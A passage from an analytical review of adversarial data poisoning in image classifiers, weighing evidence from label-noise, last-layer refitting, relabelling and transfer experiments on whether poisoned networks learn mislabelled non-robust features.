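The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 625 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, too few for bad luck to explain. Guessing labels at random would get 1,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so 625 is more than 12 standard deviations below chance.

Swapped features could produce such a result. Let q be the share of clean images on which the victim follows the wrong-class features, and a its accuracy on the rest. Under the class map, following those features always gives a wrong answer, so the total accuracy is (1 − q)·a. With invented values of 85% for q and 50% for a, the total would be 7.5%, close to the 7.25% that Fowl and colleagues measured for class-targeted poisons.

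The same formula explains why accuracy on ImageNet stayed above chance. With a = 0.5, the victim's accuracy falls below chance once q exceeds 80% on ten classes, but on 1,000 classes q must exceed 99.8%. An ImageNet model can therefore have the same q as a CIFAR-10 model that falls below chance and still stay above chance itself.

The later measurements in the previous section all stayed above 10%, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained 7.96% accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison that Fowl and colleagues released. This replication is only partly independent, because it reuses the same poisoned images and the two papers share three authors. The result did hold under a different training routine, with 60 passes through the data instead of 100. None of the ten other poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested in the same way took accuracy below 10%, though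 those made of synthetic patterns, such as random noise or coloured blocks, came close. We would expect this if meaningless cues give the model little useful information and wrong-class features mislead it.

Accuracy also depends on the model's architecture. A vision transformer trained on the adversarial poison scored 31.33%, so not all models trained on it fall below chance.

### Random and systematic label noise

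Fowl and colleagues liken training on adversarial poisons to training on mislabelled data. But networks can tolerate a lot of mislabelling, so the comparison explains the damage only if the poisons resemble a harmful kind of mislabelling.

A model can still classify clean inputs well when most of its training labels are wrong, if the errors are uniformly random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added ten randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image. Some random labels are correct by chance, so about 18% of the labels were right and each wrong class received about 9%. A 101-layer ResNet still exceeded 85% accuracy on clean test images. The wrong labels push the model towards different classes and roughly cancel out, so the correct label is the only consistent signal.

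The limit is the point at which the correct label stops being the most frequent. If a share r of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the correct label remains the most frequent as long as 1 − r > r/(K − 1). This simplifies to r < (K − 1)/K, a threshold of 90% for ten classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this threshold certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the training set grows.

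Networks trained on a limited set can do much worse than this suggests. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, describe label noise by a matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that an image of class i carries the label j. They claim that a network with enough capacity reproduces the matrix on new images:

P(the model answers j, given true class i) = T_ij

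Chen and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on half of CIFAR-10 with 70% of the labels wrong at random, and its errors on the other half closely matched T. Such a model would be right about 30% of the time on clean labels, whereas Rolnick and colleagues' network exceeded 85% with even noisier labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and repeated each image with many different labels, so memorising a single wrong label would not help. Chen and colleagues gave each image one label, which a large network can memorise. The correct class was still the most common answer in both experiments, so random label noise below the threshold cannot explain accuracy below 10%.

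Systematic errors, unlike random ones, give the network a rule to learn. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports an experiment that sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the cats as objects. The trained classifier called roughly 30% of new cats objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although the labels did not identify which animals were cats. Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favoured some wrong labels over others on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Their networks tolerated this noise until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one.

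A class-targeted poison goes well past that point. The attack adds faint ship features to all 5,000 images labeled "dog" and pushes the real ship images away from their own class. Judged by these features, the labels resemble a complete swap, in which T_ij is 1 for a single wrong class and 0 for all others. The network can learn such a swap as easily as the correct labels, since only the names of the classes have changed.

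Training accuracy also fits this comparison. The ResNet of Chen and colleagues reached only 58% accuracy on its training set at 70% random label noise, because random labels have no pattern and the images changed slightly on each pass. The poisoned ResNet-18 reached 99.99%. The networks and training routines differ, so the exact gap means little, but the poisons are clearly not as hard to fit as random labels.

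The analogy is imperfect. A network that perfectly learned a complete swap of real labels would have an accuracy near zero, while poisoned networks usually get at least 6% right. A poisoned photograph of a dog, unlike a mislabelled one, still pairs visible dog features with the correct label, and this may account for some of the correct answers.

Untargeted poisons can fall between the two kinds of noise. If they push images from many classes toward the same few classes, as Fowl and colleagues suspect happened on ImageNet, the link between feature and label becomes almost as inconsistent as under random noise.

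### Replacing only the last layer

The confusion pattern suggests that the victim model has learned useful features but attached them to the wrong labels. If so, it should be possible to keep the features and change only their labels.

In a typical image classifier, most of the layers form a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers (512 in a ResNet-18), and a last linear layer turns this list into a score for each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting for models that rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a picture. This method freezes the feature extractor and trains a new last layer on a small, better balanced set of images.

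Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied this method to poisoned networks. They saved a ResNet-18 after each of its 60 passes through the poisoned data, fitted a new last layer to each saved version using 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and reported the best result. The baseline was an untrained network with random parameters. A last layer fitted to its features reached 35.97% accuracy, since even random features carry some information about an image. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images.

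| Training data | Ordinary training | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poison, class-targeted | 7.96 | 69.99 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03 | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive noise, a synthetic pattern | 13.77 | 58.73 |
| NTGA, computed from a mathematical approximation of a network | 40.78 | 57.12 |
| Four random blocks, one pattern per class | 10.32 | 48.09 |
| One altered pixel per class | 15.35 | 47.70 |
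| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 25.75 | 43.31 |
| Error-minimising, strengthened against adversarial training | 26.86 | 41.02 |
| Error-minimising, one perturbation per image | 24.56 | 39.56 |
| Altered pixel plus error-minimising | 20.11 | 38.98 |
| None (random parameters) | not applicable | 35.97 |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49 | 34.09 |

The network with the lowest accuracy before refitting has the highest accuracy after it, 69.99%, a gain of 62 points. Refitting uses no poisoned images and cannot change the features, so the gain comes only from combining them differently. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the feature-mismatch explanation, in which training on adversarial poisons yields features that are useless for clean images.

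A high score after refitting does not show that the features came from the wrong class, because the new layer can also use the visible dog and ship features that the network learned under their correct labels. Random noise contains no class features, yet the networks trained on it still reach 66.79%.

The two cases differ in how the features change during training. With per-class random noise, the useful features appear in the first few passes, before the network relies on the noise, and then deteriorate. The 66.79% comes from an early version of the network. With the adversarial poison, the features keep improving throughout training, and the final network still reaches nearly 70% after refitting, even though its accuracy on clean images before refitting has fallen below chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain this by arguing that the adversarial perturbations contain features that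 models use for classification. On this view, a network that learns the perturbations more thoroughly also learns more about clean images.

Error-minimising poisons produce different results. Refitting brings a network trained on the per-image version to only 39.56% accuracy, less than four points above random features, and a network trained on the per-class version ends up below random features. These networks seem to have learned little besides the cue, which fits the shortcut explanation. Adversarial poisons also make models fail on clean images, but an explanation that fits them need not fit error-minimising poisons.

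Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue that all the poisoned networks learned something useful, because each had a lower test loss after refitting than the untrained network did. This is weak evidence, because the untrained network's loss is easy to beat. It was 2.379, while giving each of the ten classes equal probability yields about 2.303. The untrained network's refitted layer was right 36% of the time, so it must have been badly overconfident to have a loss above 2.303.

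The result for adversarial poisons holds on other architectures and data. Refitting gave 64.73% accuracy with a VGG-16, 71.70% with a GoogLeNet and 68.97% with a vision transformer, between 23 and 32 points above the same architectures with random parameters. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, refitting gave 87.06%, compared with 32.05% for random features. Accuracy was lower on harder tasks, at 44.37% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 20.22% on 100 ImageNet classes, but random features reached only 8.13% and 3.64%. After refitting, networks trained on per-class random noise outperformed those trained on adversarial poisons when the architecture was a VGG-16 and when the data was CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

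Someone with 5,000 clean images would do better to train a new network on them than to refit a poisoned one. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, and it reached 82.30% accuracy. The poisoned features therefore carry useful information about clean images, but they are less useful than features learned directly from clean images. Some of the shortfall may come from a mismatch between poisoned and clean features, and some from refitting only a linear layer. Refitting a network trained on clean images in the same way would help separate these causes, but the published comparison does not include this test.

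## Evidence from changing the labels

Refitting the last layer showed that a network trained on adversarial poisons learns features that help with clean images, but it didn't show which part of the poisoned images those features came from. Changing the labels before training tests this more directly. If the faint pattern on a perturbed dog photograph consists of ship features, a network trained on the photograph with the label "ship" should get better at recognising ships. Ilyas and colleagues ran this test in 2019 to study adversarial examples in general, and Fowl and colleagues later applied it to poisons.

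### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature f so that its square averages one over natural images, because otherwise doubling a feature would seem to make it twice as useful. In symbols, with E for the average over natural images, f is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. A non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

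A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum:

C(x) = sign(b + Σ w_f·f(x))

The simplest training loss is −E[y·(b + Σ w_f·f(x))]. Each feature lowers this loss by w_f times its usefulness. Robustness is not in the formula, so ordinary training does not favour robust features.

### Two relabelled training sets

To test whether non-robust features alone can teach a network, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard classifier on clean data and chose a target class t for each training image x. They then used PGD to find the nearby image x′ to which the classifier gave the lowest loss on t:

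x′ minimises L(F(x′; θ*), t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The new training set pairs each x′ with the label t. To a person, a typical entry looks like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

The budget here limits the length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) instead of the largest change to any single value. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 would give a length of about 1.74, so these perturbations are small even for poisoning research.

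Ilyas and colleagues made two such sets. In one, they drew each image's target at random from all the classes. In the other, they used the next class number as the target, so dogs (5) were labeled "frog" (6) and frogs were labeled "horse" (7). They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dogs, turtles and insects. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images with their correct labels.

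| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed class shift | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. With random targets, about one CIFAR-10 label in ten is correct by luck, so the labels give no information about the visible content. With the fixed shift, every label is wrong to a person. Both networks still learned to classify clean images far better than chance.

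### Why the fixed shift is the harder test

Random targets don't rule out learning from robust features, because an attack can also change those features slightly. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attack can change by up to 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to this feature, but the attack moves it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network can learn this weak correlation and apply it to clean images, where the feature is at full strength and predicts the correct label.

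The fixed shift closes the loophole. With two classes, every cat is labeled "dog", and the attack can only lower the feature from 1 to 0.9, which still indicates a cat. The feature's correlation with the new labels is −0.9. A network that relies on this feature learns to classify cats as dogs, so it misclassifies clean images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features, taken from a linear model. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-shift set. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share than his comparison suggests, and a more powerful model might find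 more of it. He found no sign of leakage in the fixed-shift set and considered it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the accuracy of models trained on it.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often networks learned from the visible content instead of the perturbations. A network that learned the shift from the visible content would label clean frogs as "horses". The network trained on the fixed-shift set gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted label for 16.2%. They then repeated the experiment, crafting the perturbations with an adversarially trained model, whose answers rarely change under small perturbations. This time, 5.8% of the new network's answers were correct and 65.5% followed the shift. The perturbations could not add features of the target class, so the network had only the visible content to learn from.

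### Label correction on the poisons

Fowl and colleagues applied the same idea to CIFAR-10 poisons. They corrected the labels using either hard labels (the crafting model's single most probable class) or soft labels (its probabilities for all ten classes), then trained new networks from scratch. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images. The last row is from a control experiment described below.

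| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, original labels | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Poisons, hard corrected labels | 74.95 | 78.98 | 77.72 | 78.55 | 74.33 |
| Poisons, soft corrected labels | 75.88 | 75.69 | 73.57 | 70.26 | 69.46 |
| House numbers, crafting model's labels | 31.13 | 30.19 | 40.71 | 40.31 | 34.18 |

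Changing the labels alone raises the ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 73 points. Under the strong form of the feature-mismatch explanation, accuracy should not have risen. But Fowl and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the new accuracy as almost as good as that of models trained on clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassifies 5.4% of test images, while the one trained with changed labels misclassifies 21%.

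Victims cannot use this as a defence, because they would need the crafting model, which someone has to train on clean data.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, worked out how the relabelled sets relate to poisons two years before Fowl and colleagues published their poisons. If we move every label in the fixed-shift set back by one, the perturbed dogs labelled "frog" become "dog" again, and the set becomes a class-targeted poison with its original, correct labels. Because class names are arbitrary to a network in training, a network trained on this set learns the same thing as before, except that all its answers also move back by one. It should therefore call clean frogs "dogs", and give the corresponding wrong answer for 43.7% of all clean images. Its clean accuracy should be 16.2%, the share of answers that followed the visible content before the labels were moved.

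Because of this equivalence, label correction and the heatmaps of the victim's errors should not count as two independent confirmations for a class-targeted poison. They describe essentially the same training run under different class names. The table avoids this problem because its first row matches the results for the untargeted poison. That poison can move images of one class towards different classes, so no renaming of classes turns the original labels into the corrected ones.

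### The house-number control

The corrected labels come from a trained network, so another network might learn from them even if the perturbations contained nothing useful. Each label shows which side of the crafting model's decision boundaries an image falls on. With enough labelled images, a new network might reconstruct those boundaries and classify CIFAR-10 images without learning any CIFAR-10 features from the perturbations.

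To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 crafting model to label the SVHN house numbers. The model can only output the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so every house number got a label such as "frog" or "truck". A ResNet-18 trained on the images with these labels reached 30.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the best of the five networks, a GoogLeNet, reached 40.71%.

All five results are far above 10%, so labels do transfer some of the crafting model's knowledge. They are also far below the results for corrected poisons, and Fowl and colleagues conclude that the perturbed CIFAR-10 images contain useful features of their own. The control favors this conclusion because house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles. The crafting model may not spread them evenly over its classes, so a new network may get few examples of some labels. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with wrong labels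 from a trained model would make a fairer comparison.

### Recognising cats without cat photographs

In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues relabelled class-targeted poisons, giving each image the label of the class the attack had moved it towards. The attack had moved aeroplanes towards cats, cats towards frogs and frogs towards trucks. They then removed every image that was originally a cat, so the only training images labelled "cat" were photographs of aeroplanes with small perturbations.

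The trained network recognised clean photographs of cats. It cannot have learned to do so from the visible content of the images labelled "cat", which showed wings and sky. This result is the most vivid evidence that the perturbations contain features of their target class, but Fowl and colleagues present it only as a heatmap, without an accuracy figure.

The same network failed on frogs, but much of this failure was unavoidable. The images labelled "frog" were the perturbed cats, so removing them left no examples of that label, and training does not teach a network to output a label that never occurs in its data. Its wrong answers were more informative, because it tended to label clean frogs "truck", the label given to the perturbed frog photographs.

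The network had evidently learned from the visible shape of the frogs. In the full corrected set, faint frog features appear with the label "frog" and the visible shape of a frog appears with the label "truck". A clean frog contains both, and the faint features normally determine the prediction. Removing the cat images removes the association with "frog" and leaves only the one with "truck". Fowl and colleagues likewise conclude that the network had learned features of clean frogs although it never trained on an unperturbed one.

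### From label correction to mislabelled features

The argument from these experiments to the mislabelled-features explanation has four steps:

1. In the corrected training set, the visible content of the images does not point to the right labels for clean images.
2. The labels themselves pass on too little of the crafting model's knowledge to explain the new network's accuracy.
3. The network must therefore have learned from the perturbations, which contain features that clean images of the target class share.
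4. Under the original labels, a victim learns these same features and attaches them to the wrong classes.

The claim about visible content is secure for the fixed-shift set, where Goh found no leakage, but less so for untargeted poisons. If a cat looks rather like a dog, an untargeted attack may well change the prediction to "dog", and the corrected label would then partly match the picture. Part of the 78.98% may come from such resemblances, so the lower figure of 43.7% from Ilyas and colleagues is cleaner evidence.

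The last step follows from Nakkiran's renaming argument if the poison is class-targeted. For untargeted poisons, the step needs separate evidence from the victim model's errors. Critics have objected most directly to the claim about the labels.

### Do the labels leak the crafting model's knowledge?

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have not been perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% accuracy on test images. He then labelled the training images with the network's predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly, leaving 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

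Wallace also used a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of real digits. He describes all these cases as model distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one from its outputs. On his account, training on relabelled adversarial examples is also distillation, and the perturbations are not needed for learning.

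He also gives an example with no real features. He scattered 32 random points on a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on relabelled adversarial examples made against the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would get about 16. Since the labels were random, the second network can only have recovered the first network's decision boundary.

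Engstrom and colleagues reply that distillation of this kind supports their case. Networks with a different architecture also learn from the relabelled images, and since they cannot copy the old network's parameters, they can only be learning to use the same features. If those features were useless on natural images, the new networks would do badly on clean test images. They suggest that Wallace's mislabelled photographs work similarly. A moderately accurate model may label a horse on a green background as a frog, and a network that learns to link green with "frog" from such errors will get some real frogs right.

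They consider the two-dimensional example a poor guide to deep networks. A few labelled points can determine a simple boundary, but a deep network is so flexible that its outputs on a training set may not determine it. They mention an earlier failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

The fixed-shift set allows a simpler answer, because the class map determines every label and anyone could write the labels down without running the crafting model. The labels therefore carry no information from that model, so anything the new network learns from it must come through the perturbations. The same is true of the missing-cat experiment.

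Wallace's objection is stronger against label correction on untargeted poisons, because there the crafting model chooses the labels. His 49.7% is also a better comparison than the 30.19% from house numbers, since it comes from CIFAR-10 photographs. Corrected poisons still do 29 points better, though Wallace's network had fewer than 19,000 training images and might have done better with 50,000. The soft-label results also hint that new networks don't mainly imitate the crafting model. Soft labels give more detail about that model's answers than hard labels do, so they should help a network that mainly imitates it, but four of the five architectures did worse with them.

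### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran objects to a different part of the argument. He accepts that standard attacks insert real features, but shows that an image can fool a network without containing any that another network can learn from. His method uses the crafting model f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Instead of lowering only the crafting model's loss on the target class t, each step lowers

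L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

The added term keeps the other networks predicting the correct class y, which prevents the attack from relying on features that those networks also use. At a budget of 8/255, the perturbations made the crafting model predict the target class for 98.6% of images, but made a newly trained network do so for only 0.8%.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with these images. The table shows the percentage of clean CIFAR-10 images that the new networks classified correctly, the percentage to which they gave the shifted label that training had paired with the visible content, and the percentage to which they gave any other label.

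| Perturbations | Correct | Shifted label | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: length 0.5, 100 steps | 43.7 | 16.2 | 40.1 |
| Nakkiran, standard PGD: length 2.5, 10 steps | 33.2 | 27.3 | 39.5 |
| Nakkiran, standard PGD: 8/255, 10 steps | 23.7 | 40.4 | 35.9 |
| Nakkiran, own method: 8/255, 10 steps | 2.5 | 75.9 | 21.6 |

With Nakkiran's own perturbations, the network learned almost nothing about the correct classes. It learned to recognize the visible content and apply the label shift, much as a person would. Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can be features but can also be "bugs", or quirks of a single classifier, and that the way we search for them determines which kind we find.

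Engstrom and colleagues answer that such quirks do not contradict their thesis. Useful non-robust features exist and standard attacks use them, so removing the quirks of individual models would not remove adversarial examples. They also use Nakkiran's result to argue against Wallace. The labels on Nakkiran's images match the crafting model's predictions, as they do with standard PGD, but training on these images does not transfer that model's ability. Labelled points that fit the crafting model are therefore not enough to distil it.

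Their remaining reply is weaker because it relies on a result that depends on the attack settings. Nakkiran had suggested that PGD might let some features leak in as a by-product. For example, an attack that turns a dog into a plane might make the picture bluer. Engstrom and colleagues respond that a small leak would leave the new network relying mostly on visible content, whereas theirs relied more on the non-robust features, by 43.7% to 16.2%. But Nakkiran's standard attack at 8/255, with a tenth as many PGD steps, gave the opposite result, 23.7% to 40.4%.

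By the renaming argument, we can also use these figures to predict how well the same images would work as class-targeted poisons. Nakkiran's perturbations fool the crafting model almost every time, but a victim trained on them under the original labels should still reach about 75.9% clean accuracy. Fooling the crafting model is therefore not enough to make a strong poison. With the standard 10-step attack, the victim should reach about 40.4%. This is between the results Fowl and colleagues measured for untargeted poisons, which were 76.35% with one step and 16.53% with 50. It also makes the weak result that Huang and colleagues got from 20 steps less puzzling.

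Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, since every data distribution has non-robust features by that standard. Ilyas and colleagues concede a related point, which they credit to Goh. If we add a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one, the sum can count as useful and non-robust, although nothing fragile in it predicts the class. They argue that their experiments rule this out, because an attack on such a sum would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then fail on clean ones. The evidence for mislabelled features therefore comes more from the experiments than from the definition.

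### Later accounts of what the perturbations contain

Later researchers have disputed what kind of features these are. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that people can recognise them once the noise is averaged out. For each image, they averaged 2,700 perturbations from 270 networks. The averages for untargeted attacks looked like negatives of the pictured object. Twelve people matched inverted versions of these patterns to one of 20 classes with an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

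Menn and colleagues offer this as the reason networks can learn from relabelled images. But their strongest evidence is for "masking", in which the perturbation weakens the features of an image's own class. Training on relabelled images depends on features of the target class, and for these they show a Siamese cat that gains orange fur and stronger stripes under an attack towards "tiger". They say similar results are hard to get when the two classes look very different, as aeroplanes and cats do. On their account, the features are patterns hidden by noise rather than patterns people cannot recognise, but they could still belong to the wrong class.

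Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked whether a perturbation contains features by itself. They fed a network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and correlated the scores it gave across all classes. Universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images, dominated the scores for the sum, as a strong feature would. The scores for perturbations made for one image correlated only weakly with those for the sum, and these perturbations looked like noise on their own. The researchers conclude that image-specific perturbations form features only in combination with their image. Adversarial poisons are also image-specific, so it may be more accurate to say that the perturbed image contains cat features than that the perturbation does.

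*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also takes up Nakkiran's distinction. It separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which do not, and criticises the original theory for leaving out these bugs. It accepts that networks can learn non-robust features even when the visible content suggests a different label, as in the fixed-shift set.

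*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. This interference depends on how a particular network arranges its features. The account must therefore explain why a network that starts from different random parameters can also learn from the relabelled perturbations. One possible explanation is that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways.

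### The missing 16 points

Label correction raises the ResNet-18's accuracy to 78.98%, 15.6 points short of the 94.56% it reaches on clean data. Fowl and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, which has at least three plausible causes.

The visible content may conflict with the new labels. A perturbed dog labelled "ship" still shows a dog, and the missing-cat experiment suggests that networks learn something from such visible content. The renaming argument gives a rough estimate of how much this conflict lowers accuracy. The class-targeted poison left a ResNet-18 with 7.25% clean accuracy under the original labels. If the attack reached its target on nearly every image, a network trained on the corrected version should follow the visible content on the same 7.25% of clean images. If the untargeted set behaves similarly, direct conflict would explain less than half of the gap, although it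 could also cause other errors.

The perturbations may also be too weak to contain all the features by which a network recognises the target class. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on images from Nakkiran's 10-step attack classified 23.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.98% for the 250-step attack of Fowl and colleagues. The experiments differ in other ways, including the choice of targets, but attack strength probably explains some of the 55-point gap. Even 250 steps may not produce the strongest perturbations possible within the 8/255 limit.

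Finally, some of the gap may come from a mismatch between the learned features and those in clean images. If image-specific perturbations form features only in combination with their images, a network may learn cat features as they appear on an aeroplane, which need not match those on a real cat.

A third data set built by Ilyas and colleagues bears on all three causes. To make each image, they altered a randomly chosen training photograph, without a fixed budget, until a standard network's last-layer features for it resembled those for a different photograph, and gave it the second photograph's label. The result still looked more like the starting photograph, but because that photograph was chosen at random, its visible content did not systematically contradict the label. A network trained on this set reached 87.68% on clean images, only 7.6 points below normal training. When they started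 from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy fell to 45.60%, which they tentatively attribute to a shift in the distribution of the images. Most of the loss therefore seems avoidable without the conflict and with larger changes, while mismatch can be severe when the images are unnatural enough. Because the conflict and the budget changed together, the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

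A better experiment would change these factors one at a time. It could start with photographs that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, perturb each towards a randomly chosen class with the usual crafting model and budget, and label it with that class. The visible content would then not belong to a competing class, so any gain in accuracy over ordinary corrected poisons would measure how much the conflict lowers accuracy. Repeating this with more PGD steps, and with several crafting models at once, would show how much weak perturbations lower accuracy. If accuracy on clean images then levelled off below 94% while the network still classified new perturbed images almost perfectly, the remaining gap would be a good estimate of the mismatch.

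## Evidence from transfer between models

In the relabelling experiments, new networks learned from perturbations that researchers had computed against a different network. Perturbations that exploit only one model's quirks should have little effect on other models, so how widely perturbations transfer is evidence about what they contain.

### Transfer at test time and during training

An adversarial example transfers at test time if it fools a second model as well as the one used to make it. Both models have normally learned from clean images. A poison transfers during training if images perturbed against one model ruin another model that trains on them. Zhang and colleagues describe test-time transfer as common in their survey of protective perturbations. They also point out that people protecting their pictures can rarely inspect the system that will process them, so they have to rely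 on transfer.

Shared non-robust features, which are fragile but predictive patterns, would produce both kinds of transfer. If two networks have learned from clean photographs that a certain faint texture goes with cats, adding that texture to a photograph of a dog fools both of them. A new network trained on the altered dogs tends to associate the texture with the label "dog".

Other explanations of transfer don't involve features. Networks with similar architectures may react similarly to small changes in their input. Or networks trained on the same images may place their decision boundaries in nearly the same positions, so that a perturbation that crosses one usually crosses the other. These explanations are hard to separate from the feature explanation because similar architectures may learn similar features, which would lead to similar boundaries. A useful test would change which features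 the model used to craft the perturbations relies on, while keeping its architecture the same.

Transfer during training is weaker evidence for shared features than transfer at test time. A perturbation transfers at test time only if the second model already responds to it, whereas a victim model in training can learn a pattern that it would never have picked up from clean photographs. The per-class random noise described earlier ruined a ResNet-18 even though no model was used to craft it, so a poison that works on many architectures may just be easy to learn.

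Nakkiran designed perturbations to fool the crafting model but not other networks. By the renaming argument, a victim trained on them should keep about 76% clean accuracy, so removing test-time transfer seems to remove most of a poison's strength. But these perturbations may also be harder to learn, which would weaken them for a different reason.

### Five crafting architectures

Fowl and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with four other crafting architectures, and then with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The table shows the victim models' percentage accuracy on clean images, with crafting models in rows and victim models in columns. The first row repeats the untargeted results given earlier.

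| Crafting model | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 85.58 | 81.79 | 80.99 | 80.39 | 77.70 |

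With ordinary crafting models, all 25 combinations leave the victim's accuracy below 24%. A poison's strength does not depend on matching the victim's architecture. A VGG19 is less accurate after training on ResNet-18 poisons (10.98%) than on poisons made with another VGG19 (20.88%), and the same is true of MobileNetV2 (6.11% against 9.60%).

Poisons may still work slightly better when the victim has the same architecture as the model used to make them. Given each poison's average strength and each victim's average accuracy across the 25 results, a VGG19 trained on VGG19 poisons should score about 24.8%, but it scored 20.88%. For MobileNetV2, the expected score is 11.5% and the actual score is 9.60%. For ResNet-18, the two are nearly equal. These differences are a few points at most, and the starting point of an untargeted attack could matter as much.

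All five victims are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters over it. Adversarial poisons did less harm to the vision transformers and almost none to the small fully connected network. This fits both the architecture account and the feature account. The fully connected network did poorly even on clean data, so it had evidently failed to learn many of the features that a ResNet uses, possibly including the faint ship features on a dog photograph.

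### An adversarially trained crafting model

In the last row of the table, the crafting model has the same architecture as the ResNet-18 victim but was adversarially trained. That victim keeps 81.79% accuracy, compared with 6.25% when the crafting model was not adversarially trained. This difference of more than 75 points is much larger than the effect of changing the crafting architecture, which never moved any victim's accuracy by more than 17 points. Similar architecture alone therefore cannot explain transfer during training.

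The feature account predicts this result. Adversarial training teaches a model to stop relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. PGD follows the crafting model's gradients, so it adds only patterns that model responds to. Against a robust model, it has to alter more robust features, such as the shape of the ears, and a budget of 8/255 allows only slight changes to them. The victim model therefore trains on dog images whose features, both robust and non-robust, are still mostly those of dogs. Fowl and colleagues give much the same explanation.

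The fixed-shift experiment of Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. By the renaming argument, their result with an adversarially trained crafting model implies that a class-targeted poison made with that model should leave about 65.5% clean accuracy. They used a different perturbation budget and chose targets differently from Fowl and colleagues, so the two figures need not agree closely, but both are far above chance.

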